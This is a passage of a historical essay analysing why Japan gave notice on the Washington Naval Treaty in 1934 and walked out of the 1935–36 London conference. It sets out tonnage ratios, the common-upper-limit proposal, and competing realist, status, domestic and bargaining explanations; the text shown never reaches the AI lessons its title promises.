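# Why Japan Left the Naval Treaties, 1934–36: Competing Explanations and Their Lessons for AI Agreements

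## The naval treaties, the ratios and the events of 1934–36

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the five strongest naval powers, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan then brought the arrangement to an end. On 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it was terminating the Washington treaty, as the treaty allowed, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of the London conference on a successor agreement. Both treaties ended on 31 December 1936.

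Few people in Washington or London seemed to mind the walkout. According to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, the *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement", and American and British leaders expected to win any race that followed. The essay follows the historian Stephen Pelz, who later argued that the failure in London began a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

### What the 1922 treaty limited

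After the First World War, the three largest navies were all building new warships. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, and Britain was trying to keep up with a weakened economy. On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building, scrap ships he named, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. After three months of bargaining, they agreed on a treaty based on his proposal.

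The text of the Washington Naval Treaty appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of Foreign Relations of the United States, the American government's published diplomatic papers. The main limits fell on capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty defined these as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Tonnage meant standard displacement, the weight of a ship manned and equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water for its boilers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio among the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3, which put Japan at 60 percent of the American total. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches.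 With a few exceptions, no power could lay down a new capital ship for ten years.

The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. The treaty held each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, and competition shifted to cruisers. Negotiators met at Geneva in 1927 to set such a limit but failed to agree on one.

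### The bargain over Pacific bases

Japanese naval planners had gone to Washington wanting 70 percent of American strength. The head of the delegation, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 in return for the non-fortification clause, Article XIX. It froze bases and coastal defences on listed Pacific territories as they stood in February 1922, barring new fortifications, new naval bases and the enlargement of repair facilities. The freeze covered the American territories of the Philippines and Guam, but not Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong and most British islands east of the 110th meridian, but Britain could still develop Singapore, which lies west of that line. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific to fight Japan would therefore arrive without a strong base near the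 battle.

Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) gives Kato's reasons. He thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than a few points in the ratio. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States in a building contest, and he regarded avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy as the essence of national defence.

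His chief naval adviser in Washington, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, disagreed with nearly all of this. He argued that the United States could use its industry to build warships quickly once fighting began, so Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime. He also argued that a sovereign nation had a right to parity, so 70 percent was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, witnesses saw him in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

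### The arithmetic behind 70 percent

The 70 percent standard rested on a rule of thumb about a battle fought at the end of a long voyage. Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, a 2009 article, reports that some Japanese strategists assumed an approaching fleet needed at least 50 percent superiority over the defender. If Japan's fleet is a fraction r of the American one, the American margin is 1/r − 1. Applied to the treaty's 525,000 American tons of capital ships, that gives:

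| Japan's share of American strength | American margin over Japan | Japanese capital ship tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 43 percent | 367,500 |
| 66.7 percent | 50 percent | 350,000 |
| 60 percent | 67 percent | 315,000 |

At 10 to 7, the attacker has slightly less than the margin it needs, and at 10 to 6 it has more than enough. The difference in ships is small. Japan's allowance was 35,000 tons below the break-even point, which is one battleship of the largest permitted size. It was one and a half such battleships below the 70 percent standard.

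Asada found that the Naval General Staff, the part of the Japanese navy that planned for war, obtained a confidential American war plan in October 1920. It concluded from such reports that the American navy also wanted at least three-to-two superiority, the same 50 percent margin, before advancing into the western Pacific. American officers reached a similar result by a different calculation. They assumed, Zimm writes, that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, so a force of 10 would fight as a force of 7 some 3,000 miles out. That meant an even battle against a Japanese force of 7 and a 17 percent edge against a force of 6, which the Americans thought barely adequate. Both sides therefore believed that the difference between a 60 and a 70 percent ratio decided who would probably win.

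These were planners' rules, untested in war, and they compared tonnage without considering how well either side could find the other. Japan hoped to make up its shortfall by wearing down the American fleet with submarines and light forces as it crossed the Pacific. By the Japanese rule, sinking a tenth of that fleet would have been enough, since 9 to 6 is exactly a 50 percent margin. But according to Zimm, the Japanese never located the American fleet quickly and precisely enough in their war games to do this. That made the 60 percent ratio look more dangerous over time. It does not fully explain Japan's later demands, because a fleet at 70 percent already passed the test, and by 1934 Japan was demanding a common upper limit, a single tonnage ceiling for the three largest navies.

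### What the 1930 treaty added

The London treaty extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936 and set ceilings for the smaller types (text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Heavy cruisers have guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers have smaller guns.

| Tons allowed on 31 December 1936 | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
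|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60 percent |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70 percent |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70 percent |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100 percent |
| All four types | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75 percent |

Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out the compromise after the formal sessions had stalled over cruisers. Japan's overall tonnage fell 1,290 tons short of the 70 percent standard, less than the weight of one large destroyer. In heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential to a Pacific battle, Japan got 60 percent.

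To soften this, the United States agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly. It planned to have fifteen ships totaling 150,000 tons in 1935, which put Japan's 108,400 tons at about 72 percent of the American figure. The sixteenth ship could not enter service before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938, and these additions would lower Japan's ratio to roughly 68, 64 and then 60 percent. The ratio was therefore good for Japan at signing but would start to worsen at about the time the treaty was due to expire. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, opposed these terms in Tokyo but was overruled.

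The limits set by the 1930 London treaty expired automatically on 31 December 1936. The powers were to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and the 1930 treaty did not bind the positions they could take there. The Washington treaty had no automatic end date.

### Article XXIII

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would remain in force until at least 31 December 1936. For it to end on that day, one of the five powers had to give notice by 31 December 1934. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. One power's notice would end the treaty for all five. A power had to send its notice in writing to the American government, and the notice took effect on the day it was received. All five powers then had to meet in conference within a year.

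On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty. Missing the deadline would have mattered little, since each week of delay would have extended the treaty by only a week. If Japan had given no notice at all, the cruiser limits would still have lapsed at the end of 1936, but the 60 percent ratio in battleships and carriers and the freeze on Pacific bases would have stayed in force.

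The treaty also contained a milder remedy. Article XXI let any power call the others to a conference to reconsider the terms if it believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security, but any amendment needed mutual agreement.

### From the Washington conference to the walkout

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 1921 | Hughes proposes the halt in building and the ratio |
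| 6 February 1922 | The five powers sign the Washington treaty, which takes effect on 17 August 1923 |
| 1927 | The Geneva conference on cruisers and other smaller ships fails |
| 22 April 1930 | The powers sign the London treaty |
| 1931 | Japanese forces invade Manchuria, in north-eastern China |
| 1933 | Japan announces its withdrawal from the League of Nations; President Franklin Roosevelt begins to rebuild the American fleet |
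| 1934 | Congress approves more than a hundred new ships; Japan presses for a common upper limit |
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice of termination |
| December 1935 | The conference on a new treaty opens in London |
| 15 January 1936 | The Japanese delegation walks out |
| 31 December 1936 | Both treaties end |

### The rival explanations

Several possible causes fall between 1931 and 1934, so the order of events alone cannot show which of them mattered. The explanations are also compatible with one another. Kato Kanji had already used arguments from both security and national honour in 1921.

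Two realist explanations start from power and security. In the first, Japan was a revisionist power, a state that wanted to change the existing distribution of territory and influence, and it left the treaties because naval limits stood in the way of expansion in Asia. If so, Japanese documents should tie the size of the fleet to plans for China and to keeping the United States from interfering there, and Japan should have rejected any ratio that left the Americans able to interfere. The second explanation is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke a response. On this account, Japan left because American rebuilding frightened it. If so, Japanese alarm should have risen after the American programmes of 1933 and 1934, and an offer to restrain American building should have tempted Tokyo.

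According to the status explanation, Japan left because it resented ranking below Britain and the United States, regardless of how the ratio affected its security. If so, the record should show Japan insisting on formal equality even where it added nothing to its defence, and perhaps willing to build less than its full allowance once it had that equality.

A domestic explanation attributes the exit to the victory of the Japanese navy's fleet faction, which opposed arms limitation, over its treaty faction, which accepted it. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes growing opposition during the 1920s, centred on the Naval General Staff, to the arms limitation policy of the Navy Ministry, which ran budgets and administration. A chapter titled *Return to great power competition* also describes a struggle over public opinion, which the navy tried to win back from mid-1933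 with its own publicity campaign. If this explanation is right, policy should change when the people in charge change, and the arguments that won in 1934 should be largely the ones that lost in 1922.

According to the bargaining explanation, the negotiators missed terms that all three governments would have preferred to no treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's essay gives this some support in two ways. First, Roosevelt sent the Chief of Naval Operations and a senior diplomat to London, whereas President Herbert Hoover had sent his secretaries of State and Navy in 1930. Second, Britain and the United States each had a tolerable outside option, meaning what a state expects to get if there is no agreement. If the bargaining explanation is right, Japan's instructions to its delegates should contain a fallback short of parity that London and Washington could have accepted.

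## Japan's demand for a common upper limit and how the talks ended

The 1930 treaty called for a new conference in 1935, and in May 1934 Britain invited the United States and Japan to London to prepare for it. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald and his Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, hosted the talks. Norman Davis, an experienced diplomat, led the American delegation, which included Admiral William Standley, the Chief of Naval Operations. Matsudaira, Japan's ambassador in London, had helped work out the 1930 compromise and now represented Japan. Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, joined him in October.

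The British and Americans first met without the Japanese. According to the despatch summaries in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1934, the two delegations agreed on 18 June to recommend a joint policy of preserving the fundamentals of the Washington treaty. Neither would accept even a minor change in Japan's ratio without consulting the other. They then argued for a month over Britain's wish for many more cruisers and adjourned without agreeing.

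Japan's demands grew between 1932 and 1934. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, reports that at Geneva in 1932 Japan asked for a ratio of 11 to 8 in battleships (73 percent) and 12 to 10 in heavy cruisers (83 percent), with equality in the other types. In mid-1934 Captain Shimomura Shosuke of the Naval General Staff told the American naval attaché that no delegate who signed the existing ratio could return to Japan to live. He added, however, that if the other powers conceded Japan's right to build what it thought necessary, Japan might be content with roughly the total tonnage it already had. By early September the Japanese government had decided to claim equality and to end the Washington treaty by the end of the year.

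### The proposal

Japan's delegates presented their proposal in the last week of October. They presented it orally, with no single written text, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, the Dominion's *London Naval Talks* (1934). They wanted the same ceiling on total tonnage for Japan, the United States and Britain, in place of the ratio. Each navy could divide its tonnage among types of ship as it chose, whereas the existing treaties set a separate ceiling for each type. The powers would also abolish or deeply cut the ships Japan called offensive. The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, which cites no sources, names battleships and aircraft carriers as the main ones.

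These terms suited the Japanese navy's plan to wear down an approaching American fleet, since battleships and carriers were the ships that could bring a war across the ocean. A treaty that cut those two types and let each navy divide its tonnage as it chose would have weakened the attacker and let Japan put more of its tonnage into defence.

The fullest American summary of the proposal is in Davis's January 1936 reply to it. According to Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Japan hoped for a ceiling low enough to require substantial cuts to its own fleet. Japan recognised that some countries were more vulnerable than others, and offered a small adjustment in tonnage within the common limit to allow for that.

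The *Ashburton Guardian* of 17 January 1936, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that New Zealand's delegate, Sir James Parr, told the conference the British Empire would lose about 40 percent of its naval forces under Japan's proposal, putting it below Japan's strength at the time. His description fits the total tonnage that the 1922 and 1930 treaties allowed across all types of ship. A 40 percent cut in Britain's allowance gives a ceiling of about 720,000 tons.

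| | Total allowed by the two treaties (tons) | Cut needed to reach 720,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,186,200 | 39 percent |
| Britain | 1,201,700 | 40 percent |
| Japan | 763,050 | 6 percent |

Parr may have been counting ships afloat rather than allowances, so the 720,000 tons is only illustrative. But any ceiling near Japan's existing level would have placed nearly all the scrapping on the United States and Britain, while a high ceiling would have encouraged Japan to build. Davis made this point to a Senate committee after the conference, saying that the proposal would have changed 5-5-3 into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (Davis 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). In capital ships, 3-3-3 would have required the United States and Britain to scrap 210,000 tons each. Under 5-5-5, Japan could have added 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest permitted size.

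### Equal tonnage and equal security

The Americans and British replied that equal fleets would make Japan the stronger power wherever it was likely to fight. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, Secretary of State Cordell Hull responded publicly in the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), accepting that every nation should be equal in security but denying that this required equal armaments. Davis later defined equal security as each country having the stronger defence in its own waters. He argued that this depended on ships but also on distance, fortifications, land and air forces, the length of sea routes and the position of outlying possessions. Viscount Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the conference that a power with worldwide duties needed a larger navy than one that could keep nearly all its ships close to home.

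If the United States, Britain and Japan each had 720,000 tons of warships, and the United States and Britain each kept half of theirs in the Atlantic and European waters, those two could each send 360,000 tons to the Pacific. Japan's fleet would be twice the size of either force. The two forces together would only equal it, and neither country had promised to fight alongside the other.

How much the ceiling mattered to the United States depended on the share of its fleet that it could send west:

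| Share of American fleet in the Pacific | American tons per 100 Japanese tons, at 5:3 | American tons per 100 Japanese tons, at equal tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 167 | 100 |
| Three quarters | 125 | 75 |
| Half | 83 | 50 |

Under the 5:3 ratio, the United States could outnumber Japan in the Pacific by sending more than 60 percent of its fleet there. A common upper limit would have prevented this even if the United States kept no ships in the Atlantic.

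Britain had a stronger case against equal limits, because it had possible enemies in Europe. In March 1934 the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, proposed that Britain build against Japan and the strongest European navy combined, as Hall describes. Under the Washington limits on capital ships, Britain could send enough to the Far East to match Japan's 315,000 tons and still have 210,000 at home, compared with 175,000 each for France and Italy. With equal fleets, matching Japan would leave Britain nothing for Europe. Australia and New Zealand, which relied on British ships for protection, opposed Japan's plan.

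The American case is less convincing under the American navy's rule of thumb that a force of 10 fought as a force of 7 some 3,000 miles from its base. If both countries had equal fleets, each would have an advantage of 10 to 7 near home, which is what Davis meant by equal security. The United States would keep some advantage near home as long as less than 30 percent of its ships were in the Atlantic. Under the 5:3 ratio, the whole American fleet would reach Japanese waters with a slight edge, 7 to 6. Davis's claim that the existing treaties already gave Japan a superior defence at home holds only if the United States left more than a seventh of its fleet behind.

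This calculation is crude and leaves out the American possessions in the western Pacific. With equal fleets, the United States could probably have defended its own coast but not the Philippines. Hall points out that any fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether American strength near Japan was defensive.

### Japan's answer

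Japan's delegates replied that a country could not be equally secure if a treaty denied it an equal right to arm. Admiral Kato Kanji had called equality of armaments "the prerogative of every independent nation" in the Japanese press in 1933. In London, Japan also made a military argument. Davis quoted the Japanese delegation as saying that a low common ceiling and the removal of offensive ships would "create a state of nonaggression and nonmenace". No navy would then be strong enough to cross an ocean and threaten another, and Britain and the United States would need fewer ships to protect their distant possessions.

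The American and Japanese delegations spent much of a meeting on 31 October 1934 arguing over whether improvements in warships since the treaties were signed had changed the relative security the treaties had fixed. Hull's summary of the talks, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, records that Davis also challenged the claim that a smaller navy hurt Japan's prestige, pointing to the difference in size between the American and Japanese armies.

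Davis rejected Japan's distinction between offensive and defensive ships because, he said, a ship's character depended entirely on how a country used it. He also argued that the common upper limit kept the ratio system and merely set the ratio at parity, and that a small adjustment for special needs could not make up for geography. Monsell added that giving every country the right to build up to one ceiling might encourage countries with small navies to enlarge them. The Irish Free State's delegate, John Dulanty, took no side on the merits but observed that his country, which had no navy, would have the same theoretical right as the others.

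Dulanty's remark exposed a weakness in the argument from right. If sovereignty alone entitled a country to an equal fleet, every sovereign country would be entitled to one, but Japan's proposal set out to limit the three largest navies. The objection is weaker against the military argument, which required only a low enough ceiling and a clear enough distinction between types of ship to make an attack across the Pacific impractical. A submarine that could sink an approaching battleship could also sink merchant ships on the routes Britain depended on, so the distinction was hardest for Britain to accept, as it had the most trade to protect.

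### A ceiling Japan did not intend to reach

On 23 November 1934 Simon told Davis about his latest conversations with Matsudaira. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), Matsudaira still wanted a common upper limit but was satisfied that Japan "would never build up to that limit". He said that agreement on the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference in Japan. But he did not think his government could accept a British suggestion to fix each country's building programme by contract.

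Japan was asking for ships it said it did not want while refusing to promise not to build them. Matsudaira's remark that Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance" helps explain why. A binding programme would have put a lower figure for Japan back into a treaty, which was what Japan was trying to escape. It would also have reduced Japan's freedom to choose its own mix of ships. Matsudaira told Simon that Japan would find it very difficult to limit the size and guns of individual ships without also limiting total tonnage, because it might have to keep its freedom to choose types of ship.

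For the British and Americans, an informal assurance was a poor substitute for a limit. A later Japanese government could build up to the ceiling without breaking any promise, and Britain and the United States, which would already be at the ceiling, could not build more in response. Their planners would have had to prepare for the fleet the treaty allowed, whatever Matsudaira expected Japan to build.

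Japan repeated the assurance for the next two years. Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* reports that after the walkout a spokesman said Japan neither wanted nor meant to build up to the British and American level, though he also complained about American construction. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) reports that the Japanese press quoted the Navy Minister as denying, in December 1936, that his new programme aimed at parity in numbers. These statements agree with what Shimomura had said in mid-1934, before the talks, which makes it less likely that Matsudaira was improvising. But none of them committed Japan to anything, and a government planning to build to the limit would have had reason to say the same.

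### The end of the 1934 talks

By 29 October Matsudaira had told Davis that Japan would definitely end the Washington treaty before the end of the year. Britain and the United States then had to decide whether to go on talking. The British looked for a compromise, including a preamble that recognised equal sovereign rights while the building programmes kept the fleets near their existing strengths. The Americans wanted to end the talks. In November Davis told the British that his government thought it essential for the Japanese to go home with nothing, since any concession would look like a diplomatic victory for the militarists. MacDonald disagreed. He thought the Japanese did not need concessions and only wanted to show that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end.

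Simon also pressed Matsudaira on the rest of the Pacific settlement, including the non-fortification clause. Matsudaira, speaking unofficially, replied that he was quite certain Japan would favour continuing a clause of that kind. Japan wanted to end the ratio, but its ambassador expected it to favour keeping at least some of what it had received in return.

Japan also tried to avoid acting alone. Matsudaira asked Simon whether Japan really had to denounce the treaty single-handed. Simon took this as an invitation for Britain to join in, and declined. Japan also asked France and Italy, and both refused. On 5 December Davis warned the Japanese that the United States would treat notice of termination as the end of the conversations. The three delegations met on 19 December and adjourned, agreeing to reconvene when Britain invited them.

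Yamamoto was still discussing technical questions with Standley on 28 December, and the Americans believed that he was exploring, on his own initiative, whether Japan could propose extending the limits on certain types of ship. The next day Japan's ambassador in Washington, Saito Hiroshi, handed Hull the notice. Hull said publicly that the United States would negotiate whenever agreement seemed possible.

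### The conference and the walkout

In June 1935 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported on a conversation between his naval attaché and Admiral Kobayashi Seizo, a member of Japan's Supreme War Council. Grew wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that there was reason to believe the navy's views might already be changing. If they were, the instructions of the delegates Japan sent to London did not reflect the change.

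The conference opened on 9 December 1935 with France and Italy also present. Admiral Nagano Osami, who led the Japanese delegation with the diplomat Nagai Matsuzo, again proposed the common upper limit. The United States proposed that all the navies shrink by the same proportion. Press reports put the cut at 20 percent, and one claimed that Nagano had rejected it because the Japanese public feared an American attack. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* reports that both delegations denied he had said so. Japan had a clear reason to dislike the proposal, since a 20 percent cut in capital ships would have reduced the American allowance to 420,000 tons and Japan's to 252,000, still 60 percent of the American figure.

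In January the argument turned to procedure. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1936 shows that the Americans pressed for an early decision on the common upper limit and that Anthony Eden, by then Foreign Secretary, agreed. The Japanese wanted to take up other matters first, but the British refused. In Tokyo the navy wanted the delegation to leave at once, while the Foreign Ministry wanted to avoid being blamed for a complete rupture. Foreign Minister Hirota Koki won that dispute. Grew believed the two ministries differed over tactics but agreed on the objective.

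Hirota's victory delayed Japan's withdrawal by only a few days. According to Papers Past's *Japan and Naval Conference*, the delegation's new instructions were to avoid forcing a formal decision and to make a final effort to justify the proposal. On 15 January 1936 Nagano explained the proposal again to the conference's main committee. Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, South Africa and India opposed it, and France and Italy had already practically agreed to reject it too. The Japanese delegation then withdrew by letter, citing the lack of general support for its basic principles.

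Americans disagreed at once about what the withdrawal meant. Senator Key Pittman reportedly said that Japan had left to start a naval race, and that future attempts at limitation would be futile. Davis disagreed in a telegram the next day. The State Department's Far Eastern division then wrote a memorandum disputing some of what Davis had said.

### The treaty signed without Japan

The remaining powers kept negotiating, and President Roosevelt still hoped for an agreement that kept total tonnage within the existing limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them. But, as Davis told the Senate committee, every power at the conference except the United States and Britain refused to continue the old limits and ratios. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed on 25 March 1936 therefore did not limit the size of any fleet. Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions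 over its invasion of Ethiopia, did not sign.

The treaty instead limited the size and guns of individual ships. Capital ships could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 14 inches, down from 16. The limits were 23,000 tons for aircraft carriers, 8,000 for light cruisers and 2,000 for submarines. The signatories also agreed to notify one another of new construction in advance. In place of a limit on total tonnage, Davis and Eden exchanged notes affirming that the American and British navies would remain equal. Roosevelt suggested that the notes did not need to be made public.

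Because Japan had not signed, the treaty needed ways for its members to respond if Japan built larger ships. The escalator clause, which American negotiators had sought, raised the gun limit from 14 inches to 16 if any power that had signed the Washington treaty did not accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. A separate article let a member depart from the limits if its security required it because another country had built a capital ship, carrier or submarine that exceeded them.

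Britain tried to persuade Japan to accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns. Early in 1937 its ambassador prepared to tell Tokyo that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan must decide whether to be the only country opposing it. The Navy Minister had explained the previous December that Japan would not join the treaty as a whole because it did not require signatories to disclose their entire defence plans to one another. Japan did not accept the gun limit, and the United States used the escalator clause to put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. In 1938 the treaty's members raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons.

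## Continental expansion after Manchuria as a reason to leave

The first realist explanation starts with Japan's expansion on the Asian mainland. In September 1931 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded a railway in southern Manchuria, began seizing the rest of the region from China. A year later Japan recognised a new state there, Manchukuo, and in March 1933 it gave notice that it was leaving the League of Nations.

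After Japan took Chinese territory against the wishes of the other powers, it had reason to expect that the United States or Britain would one day try to stop it. Either would have to act mainly by sea. A stronger Japanese fleet would make that too dangerous, but the treaties held Japan to 60 percent of American strength in battleships. James Crowley's *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966) and Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), both standard histories, make versions of this argument.

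The American government tied Japan's conduct in China to the naval bargain. According to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, an overview from Japan's digital archive of Asian historical records, President Hoover criticised Japan on moral grounds but imposed no sanctions. In January 1932 his Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, declared that the United States would not recognise changes made by force. Stimson later warned in a public letter to a senator that Japan had broken the Nine-Power Treaty, the 1922 agreement to respect China's territory and keep its trade open to all. He argued that this would release the United States from its promise not to fortify Guam and the Philippines. Japan had accepted the 60 percent ratio in return for that promise, so by keeping Manchuria it might now lose the best part of the bargain.

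The League exit raised a second naval problem. Japan held a League mandate over former German islands in the central Pacific, on the route an American fleet would take. The U.S. State Department's summaries for 1934 record that members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, discussed whether the League might demand the islands back, since Japan's withdrawal was due to take effect in March 1935. According to Grew, Foreign Minister Hirota told the Diet on 31 January 1934 that the islands should naturally have become Japanese territory. In the same speech, Hirota doubted that limiting navies by ratio was rational and said he could not imagine Manchuria becoming an issue at the naval conference.

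But the 60 percent ratio had not prevented Japan from conquering Manchuria in 1931–32, when neither the American nor the British navy intervened. The argument therefore works only if Japan feared future interference or wanted more than Manchuria.

### The cabinet's plans for East Asia

Japanese policy in 1933 and 1934 gives some support to both possibilities. In October 1933 the prime minister and the foreign, war, navy and finance ministers met five times, at the Five Ministers' Conference, to settle the main lines of policy. *War and Diplomacy in Modern Japan* (Hattori 2025), a biography of Hirota, describes his efforts to restrain the war minister, General Araki Sadao, who wanted a hard line against the Soviet Union. On 21 October Hirota told the full cabinet that Japan, China and Manchukuo should cooperate "under the guidance of the Empire". The cabinet's public statement promised to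 pursue its policies by diplomatic means.

The cabinet therefore wanted Japan to lead East Asia, a revisionist aim, but hoped to achieve it without fighting another great power. Hirota's programme did not obviously need a fleet as large as America's. Araki linked expansion in Asia to naval parity more directly. Time's *Araki on His Own* reports that he called for parity that autumn and attacked the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, for trimming both services' budgets. He said that without the army's programme and the navy's next building plan, the people of Asia would become "permanent servants of the white races". Araki was fighting for his own budget, so he had good reason to attach it to a popular cause.

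Some naval officers shared his view of Asia. Hirota and two naval opponents of the treaties, Suetsugu Nobumasa and Ishikawa Shingo, were among the forty founders of the Greater Asia Society in March 1933. The society wanted a league of Asian nations under Japanese leadership. In October 1933 Ishikawa drafted a secret plan for the next naval conference, which proposed ending the Washington treaty if Britain and the United States refused Japan's demands. Ishikawa evidently wanted both Japanese leadership in Asia and an end to the treaty, but his membership in the society does not prove that he wanted to end the treaty because of China.

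The clearest statement of Japan's claims in China came on 17 April 1934, when Amau Eiji, the Foreign Ministry's press chief, told reporters that Japan would oppose foreign powers supplying China with arms, military aircraft, military instructors or political loans. Western governments took this as an Asian version of the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of excluding European powers from Latin America. On 25 April Hirota told Grew that Amau had spoken without his knowledge or approval and had given the world a false impression.

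This was misleading at best. Hattori shows that Amau's words repeated almost all of a telegram sent on 13 April to Japan's minister in China. Vice-Minister Shigemitsu Mamoru had made an official rewrite the telegram twice, and Hirota had signed it. The British had broken Japan's codes and knew that the statement matched the telegram. In its reply, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *U.S. aide-mémoire to Japan on Amou's Statement* (1934), the United States said that the indications of Japan's attitude came from sources too authoritative to ignore. After the war the IMTFE, the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo, concluded that the statement truly represented Japanese policy in China.

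The Amau statement is good evidence that Japan expected foreign interference and meant to prevent it, but weaker evidence that Japan wanted more battleships for that purpose. The interference Amau described consisted of aircraft, instructors and loans, and in February Grew had reported Japanese anxiety about American help for Chinese aviation. A bigger fleet could not stop Americans from training Chinese pilots. At most, it could discourage Washington from going further if Japan used force to stop them.

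Navy Minister Osumi Mineo came closer to giving this reason in a speech to prefectural governors on 9 May. The newspaper article *THE JAPANESE NAVY* reports him saying that Japan must seize the chance to free itself from the naval treaties and protect its security "in conformity with the new international situation". That phrase could refer to Manchuria and the League. But Osumi had just complained about the way other powers were arming, especially in the Far East, so he may have been thinking mainly of American ships.

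### The offer to divide the Pacific

If Japan wanted a larger fleet to keep the United States out of East Asia, an American promise to stay out should have mattered a great deal to it, and Japan tried to get one. On his way to Washington as the new ambassador, Saito Hiroshi dined in London with an American diplomat. According to Atherton, in *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said he aimed to persuade Americans that Japan had been right in principle in Manchuria, though wrong in method, and to persuade the politically minded officers at home that they had nothing to fear from the United States.

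On 23 February 1934, Baron Sakamoto Toshiatsu suggested in the upper house of the Diet that the United States could recognise Japan's naval dominance in the western Pacific and Japan could recognise America's in the eastern Pacific. Hirota replied, according to press reports that Grew sent to Washington, that both countries seemed to be considering "a partition of the Pacific" or a guarantee of Philippine independence. He did not expect much difficulty if the Americans were willing, and he expected Saito to take up the matter.

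On 16 May 1934, at a private meeting in Hull's apartment, Saito handed over a memorandum, marked secret and described as his "private thoughts", which proposed a joint declaration of policy by the two governments. According to Hull's memoirs, as quoted in Meyers's *Notes on The Memoirs of Cordell Hull*, a blogger's commentary hostile to American policy, each country would establish "a reign of law and order" in the regions next to its own. Hull thought this would shut other countries out of the region around Japan except on Japan's terms. In his own record of the meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1934), Hull wrote that he had wondered aloud how quickly Japan meant to expand its commerce, and had left the question broad enough to cover political expansion too.

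Hull and Saito met again on 19 May. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that Hull asked whether Japan's claim to a special interest in the peace of eastern Asia meant an "overlordship of the Orient". Saito denied it. He said his government did not want to denounce the treaties on China and would oppose any discussion of Far Eastern politics in the coming naval talks. On 29 May Hull turned down the joint declaration.

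The order of events partly fits the realist account. Japan asked for political recognition of its position, the Americans refused, and by early September the cabinet had decided to claim naval equality and end the treaty. But the navy had not waited for Hull's answer. Osumi had called for freedom from the treaties a week before Saito made his offer, and Ishikawa had drafted his plan the previous October.

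In March 1935 Saito told the Welsh journalist Jones (1935) that an agreement with the United States could rest on American recognition of Manchukuo, an end to the ban on Japanese immigration, and naval equality. He did not offer to give up equality in exchange for recognition, as might have been expected if Japan wanted equality only to protect Manchuria, though a negotiator may ask for everything at the start.

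### The navy's demands before Manchuria

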